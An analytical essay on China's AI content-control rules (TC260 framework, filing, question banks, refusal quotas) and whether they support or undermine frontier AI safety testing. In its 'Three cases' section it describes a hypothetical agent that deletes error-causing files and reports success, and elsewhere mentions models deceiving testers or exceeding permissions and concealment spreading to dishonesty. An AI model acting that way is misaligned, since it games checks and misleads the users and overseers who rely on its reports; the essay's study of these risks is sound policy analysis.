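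The 2023 draft had two other rules tied to online censorship. It banned training on information that the authorities had blocked under China's cybersecurity laws, and it required providers to check user input in every conversation to guide the model towards "positive" content. The final standard has neither rule, but the keyword library still only has to cover the 17 risks on core values and discrimination, so a provider can comply without listing any pathogens or types of malware.

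### Using the content machinery for frontier risks

Some people see the content rules as a foundation for frontier safety. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Filing lets the state hold back a public service until the provider has tested it.
2. Providers already keep data records, write test questions and employ people to grade answers.
3. These tools work for any subject, so regulators could add pathogens or cyberattacks.
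4. China can therefore introduce frontier tests sooner than a country that has to start from nothing.

Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, by a participant in unofficial talks between the two countries, reports that many Chinese experts consider China's system fairly comprehensive. Some ask why the United States, which has no basic federal framework, presents itself as the leader on AI safety. In CCTV News's report on Framework 3.0, Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies describes a system that combines companies' self-assessments, third-party verification and spot checks by regulators. He also wants the tests to change as the technology develops, which would allow them to cover new risks.

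Some evidence supports the third premise. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network that represents China in talks with other countries' AI safety institutes. Some of its members test models both for output that harms China's national image and for advice on making dangerous chemicals. So the same organisations can do both kinds of testing, although Singer and colleagues caution that the quality of the tests is sometimes unclear.

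American participants in the unofficial talks object that frontier models create new kinds of risk that existing legal systems were not designed to handle. They worry about models that deceive people or take resources without permission, and a bank of questions is a poor way to detect either. Wang Zhiwei, the official quoted by CCTV News, said regular testing was lacking for guardrails, contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components. The last two problems are much closer to what the existing rules cover than deception is. If regular tests for them are still missing three years after the Interim Measures, a filing system alone will not lead to tests for deception.

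The first two premises are true, at least for public services, but the third is true only of dangers that appear in a model's answer to a question. China has a useful head start in staff and legal authority, but a much smaller one in testing.

### Effort and the wrong skill

Foreign analysts more often make the opposite argument, that content control crowds out frontier safety:

1. Companies and regulators have limited staff and attention for safety.
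2. The duties that can stop a product from launching are mostly about content.
3. Those duties reward a company for recognising forbidden subjects and steering its model away from them.
4. Frontier safety depends on other skills, such as finding out what a model can do and noticing when it acts without permission.
5. Content control therefore leaves frontier safety worse off.

Matt Sheehan thinks compulsory checks leave Chinese companies with little appetite for voluntary ones. Bit Wise reports that NetEase advises developers to write 5,000 to 10,000 test questions, although the standard requires only 2,000, and that large companies probably have whole teams working on content control after launch. Still, at five minutes a question, one person could write 10,000 questions in about five months. That is a burden for a start-up but not for Alibaba, so the question banks alone cannot explain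 why a large company neglects frontier tests.

The claim about skill is more convincing. An Alibaba white paper that Bit Wise quotes attributes content risk largely to malicious users and recommends controlling them as one of the most effective measures. Controlling users makes sense for a chatbot, but it does not help when an agent breaks rules that its user wanted it to follow. The system may also reward good paperwork over good practice. Bit Wise cites L-Squared, an anonymous technology worker in Beijing, who argues that companies may train on non-compliant data and hide it from regulators. A company that does this is unlikely to report a dangerous ability in its own model.

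Wen Yuheng, a Chinese scholar, describes the problem in similar terms but does not blame content control. He told CCTV News that governance used to deal with real-world behaviour and information projected into cyberspace, but that with agents, actions in cyberspace now spill over into the physical world. If he is right, rules that assess text will miss a growing share of the harm.

But the conclusion also assumes that companies would spend the freed effort on frontier safety, when they might spend it on better products. Singer and colleagues found that by 2023 the government had already moderated its focus on content to promote innovation. The final Interim Measures were less restrictive than the draft and gave development and safety equal emphasis. Economic growth may therefore compete with frontier safety more than censorship does.

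The content rules have not prevented Chinese scientists from working on catastrophic risks. Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, told a Shanghai conference in 2024 that humans would be "eliminated" if they did nothing about AI. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences has warned the United Nations Security Council about possible human extinction. Chinese researchers also built SALAD-Bench, a set of tests that covers chemical, biological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks and psychological manipulation, but no rule requires companies to use it.

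### Control by whom?

A third argument treats content control and frontier safety as parts of one project:

1. Content control keeps a model's words within limits set by the state and the developer.
2. Frontier safety keeps a model's actions within limits set by the same two parties.
3. Both rely on filtered data, safety training, testing and the power to shut a service down.
4. Nobody can therefore approve of one and reject the other.

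TC260's framework supports the first three premises. One of its principles calls, in a single sentence, for timely action against threats to the public's rights, national security and human survival. Its section on model risks covers attackers who get a model to produce illegal information and, directly after, models that deceive their testers.

Control is also a central idea for influential Chinese scholars. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister now at Tsinghua University, led the drafting of 2019 principles under which AI should be safe and controllable. Xue Lan, also at Tsinghua, chaired the advisory body behind the 2021 ethical norms, which call for AI to remain under human control at all times. Neither text implies the fourth premise. A critic of censorship could accept the first three premises and conclude that frontier safety is suspect too, since a more obedient model is also more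 useful to a censor.

The framework lists refusing a user's instructions among the dangerous things a model might do, yet under the standard a model should refuse at least 95 percent of the questions in one of its banks. These positions are consistent only if the state and the developer have more authority over the model than the user does. Frontier safety also needs such a ranking, because a model should not obey a terrorist. But it does not follow that the state should also decide what a model tells a student about history.

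The fourth premise is wrong, because content control and frontier safety can each exist without the other. China regulated AI content for years with almost no attention to frontier risks. The American experts in Geopolitechs' account suggest cooperation on biosecurity assessments, agent permissions and red teaming, none of which requires a list of forbidden political content.

Content control and frontier safety are harder to separate in practice. If the CAC gained the power to check whether unreleased models help with pathogens, it could use the same access to check their political answers. Some Chinese experts similarly fear that the United States could use joint safety tests to collect intelligence on Chinese companies. One safeguard would be to give frontier testing to a separate body with a published list of risks and no authority over political content.

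### Three cases

The differences become clearer when one model, or an agent built on it, faces three situations:

| Situation | Closest of the 31 risks | Test that could catch a bad result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A question about a banned political event | Harm to the national image, undermining social stability, false and harmful information | Tests of answers and refusals |
| A request for help with a pathogen | Terrorism, national security, harm to health or other illegal content, depending on the request | The same tests, if the provider includes such questions |
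| An agent that deletes files to finish a task | None, except perhaps the catch-all for violating other people's rights | None |

If a user asks what happened in Tiananmen Square in June 1989, whether the answer passes depends on the grader, because the list of risks names no events. A grader could count an accurate account of the killings as harming the national image, or as false information if it contradicts the official version. The wording of the standard requires the model to answer such a question, but a provider may still put it in the bank of questions to refuse. The official account passes both the test of answers and the test for unnecessary refusals, while a frank account probably fails the test of answers.

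A user might ask a model how to make a dangerous virus spread more easily. If the user announces a plan to kill people, the request is obviously extreme and the model has to refuse. But a researcher could ask the same question in the same words. If the user gives no purpose, a grader has to fit the answer under national security, harm to health or the catch-all for illegal content, because none of the 31 risks mentions biological weapons.

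The provider may never ask such a question. If it includes five in a bank of 2,000, a model that helps with all of them scores only about a quarter of a percentage point lower than one that refuses them. A model that refuses gets the same score whether or not it has the knowledge.

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to make a piece of software pass its checks, and the agent deletes the files that cause the errors and reports success. Its message contains no incitement, discrimination or pornography. The message is misleading, but the standard applies its two risks about inaccurate and useless content only to sensitive services such as medicine and finance. The standard also asks for technical measures to make output match the user's intent, but the assessor only checks that such measures exist. The programmer can complain through the provider's channel, but only after the files have been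 deleted.

TC260's framework warns of agents that misunderstand what the user wants, exceed their permissions or carry out sensitive operations. To test for these failures, a tester would give the agent a realistic task on a copied set of files and compare the files before and after. Rare failures take many runs to detect. If the agent deletes something important once in 100 attempts on average, the tester would need about 300 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing it happen.

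The pathogen case supports the first argument, because regulators could require more such questions and set a much higher pass mark for them. The agent case supports the second, since a company could perfect its model's answers to all 2,000 questions without learning anything about what its agent does. On the third argument, the political question and the deleted files involve opposite failures of control. The model withholds political information from the user on the state's behalf, while the agent that deletes files acts against the user on nobody's behalf. Preventing an agent from doing this does not require a model to withhold information for the state.

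### Access to information and accuracy

Critics object that the content rules deprive people of information. When the Provisions took effect during the coronavirus outbreak, Business Insider described them as effectively allowing only "positive" posts. This overstates the text, which encourages positive content but does not ban everything else. The vaguer categories can still do a lot of damage. Before officials confirm a new disease, when people most need early warnings, a warning about it might look like a rumour that disturbs the social order or an improper comment on a disaster.

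Content control is harder to notice in a chatbot than on social media, because a deleted post leaves a visible gap, while a fluent answer with omissions or official framing does not.

The standard's idea of accuracy does not solve this, because it asks providers to bring answers closer to "common scientific knowledge and mainstream perception". Scientific knowledge and mainstream perception agree on the boiling point of water, but the mainstream view in China of a famine or a political purge is partly a product of what the state has allowed people to publish. A model can therefore repeat an official falsehood and count as accurate. The 2023 draft banned erroneous content, while the final text only asks providers to reduce it, which is more realistic but keeps the same reference point for accuracy.

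Content control may also weaken frontier safety. A model that leaves out an event it has information about is concealing knowledge, and concealment is one of the behaviours TC260 fears in advanced models. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's experiments with contaminated data suggest that dishonesty learned in one subject can spread to others. Those experiments did not involve political omissions, so the connection is only a hypothesis. Chinese laboratories could test it by comparing versions of a model with and without political training.

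Developers have also asked for looser rules, but not for the sake of free expression. The Alibaba article that called for lighter control of training data proposed keeping three "red lines": national security, personal information and trade secrets. Lighter control would allow models to be trained on more information without necessarily giving users access to more of it.

Defenders of the rules can reply that every country restricts some output, and other countries do restrict much of what is on the list. Many democracies also have laws against incitement to terrorism, defamation and breaches of privacy, and American companies train their models to refuse some requests without being legally required to. The American experts in Geopolitechs' account reject the claim that their country has no AI regulation, pointing to California's law and federal consumer protection rules. The Chinese standard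 also limits unnecessary refusals, which a defender could fairly cite as a protection for users.

The reply works less well for the rest of the list. Withholding instructions for a pathogen keeps a weapon from a few dangerous people and does little harm to everyone else. But when a model withholds facts about a massacre by the army, it keeps citizens from judging their own government, which wrote the rule and benefits from it. Bans on harming the state's honour or opposing the constitution's basic principles also protect those in power, unlike a ban on defaming a private person.

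Secrecy makes the restrictions harder to challenge. Providers give their keyword lists and question banks to the authorities, but the standard does not require them to publish either. A user who suspects an answer is incomplete can complain to the provider, but cannot check whether the subject is on a list.
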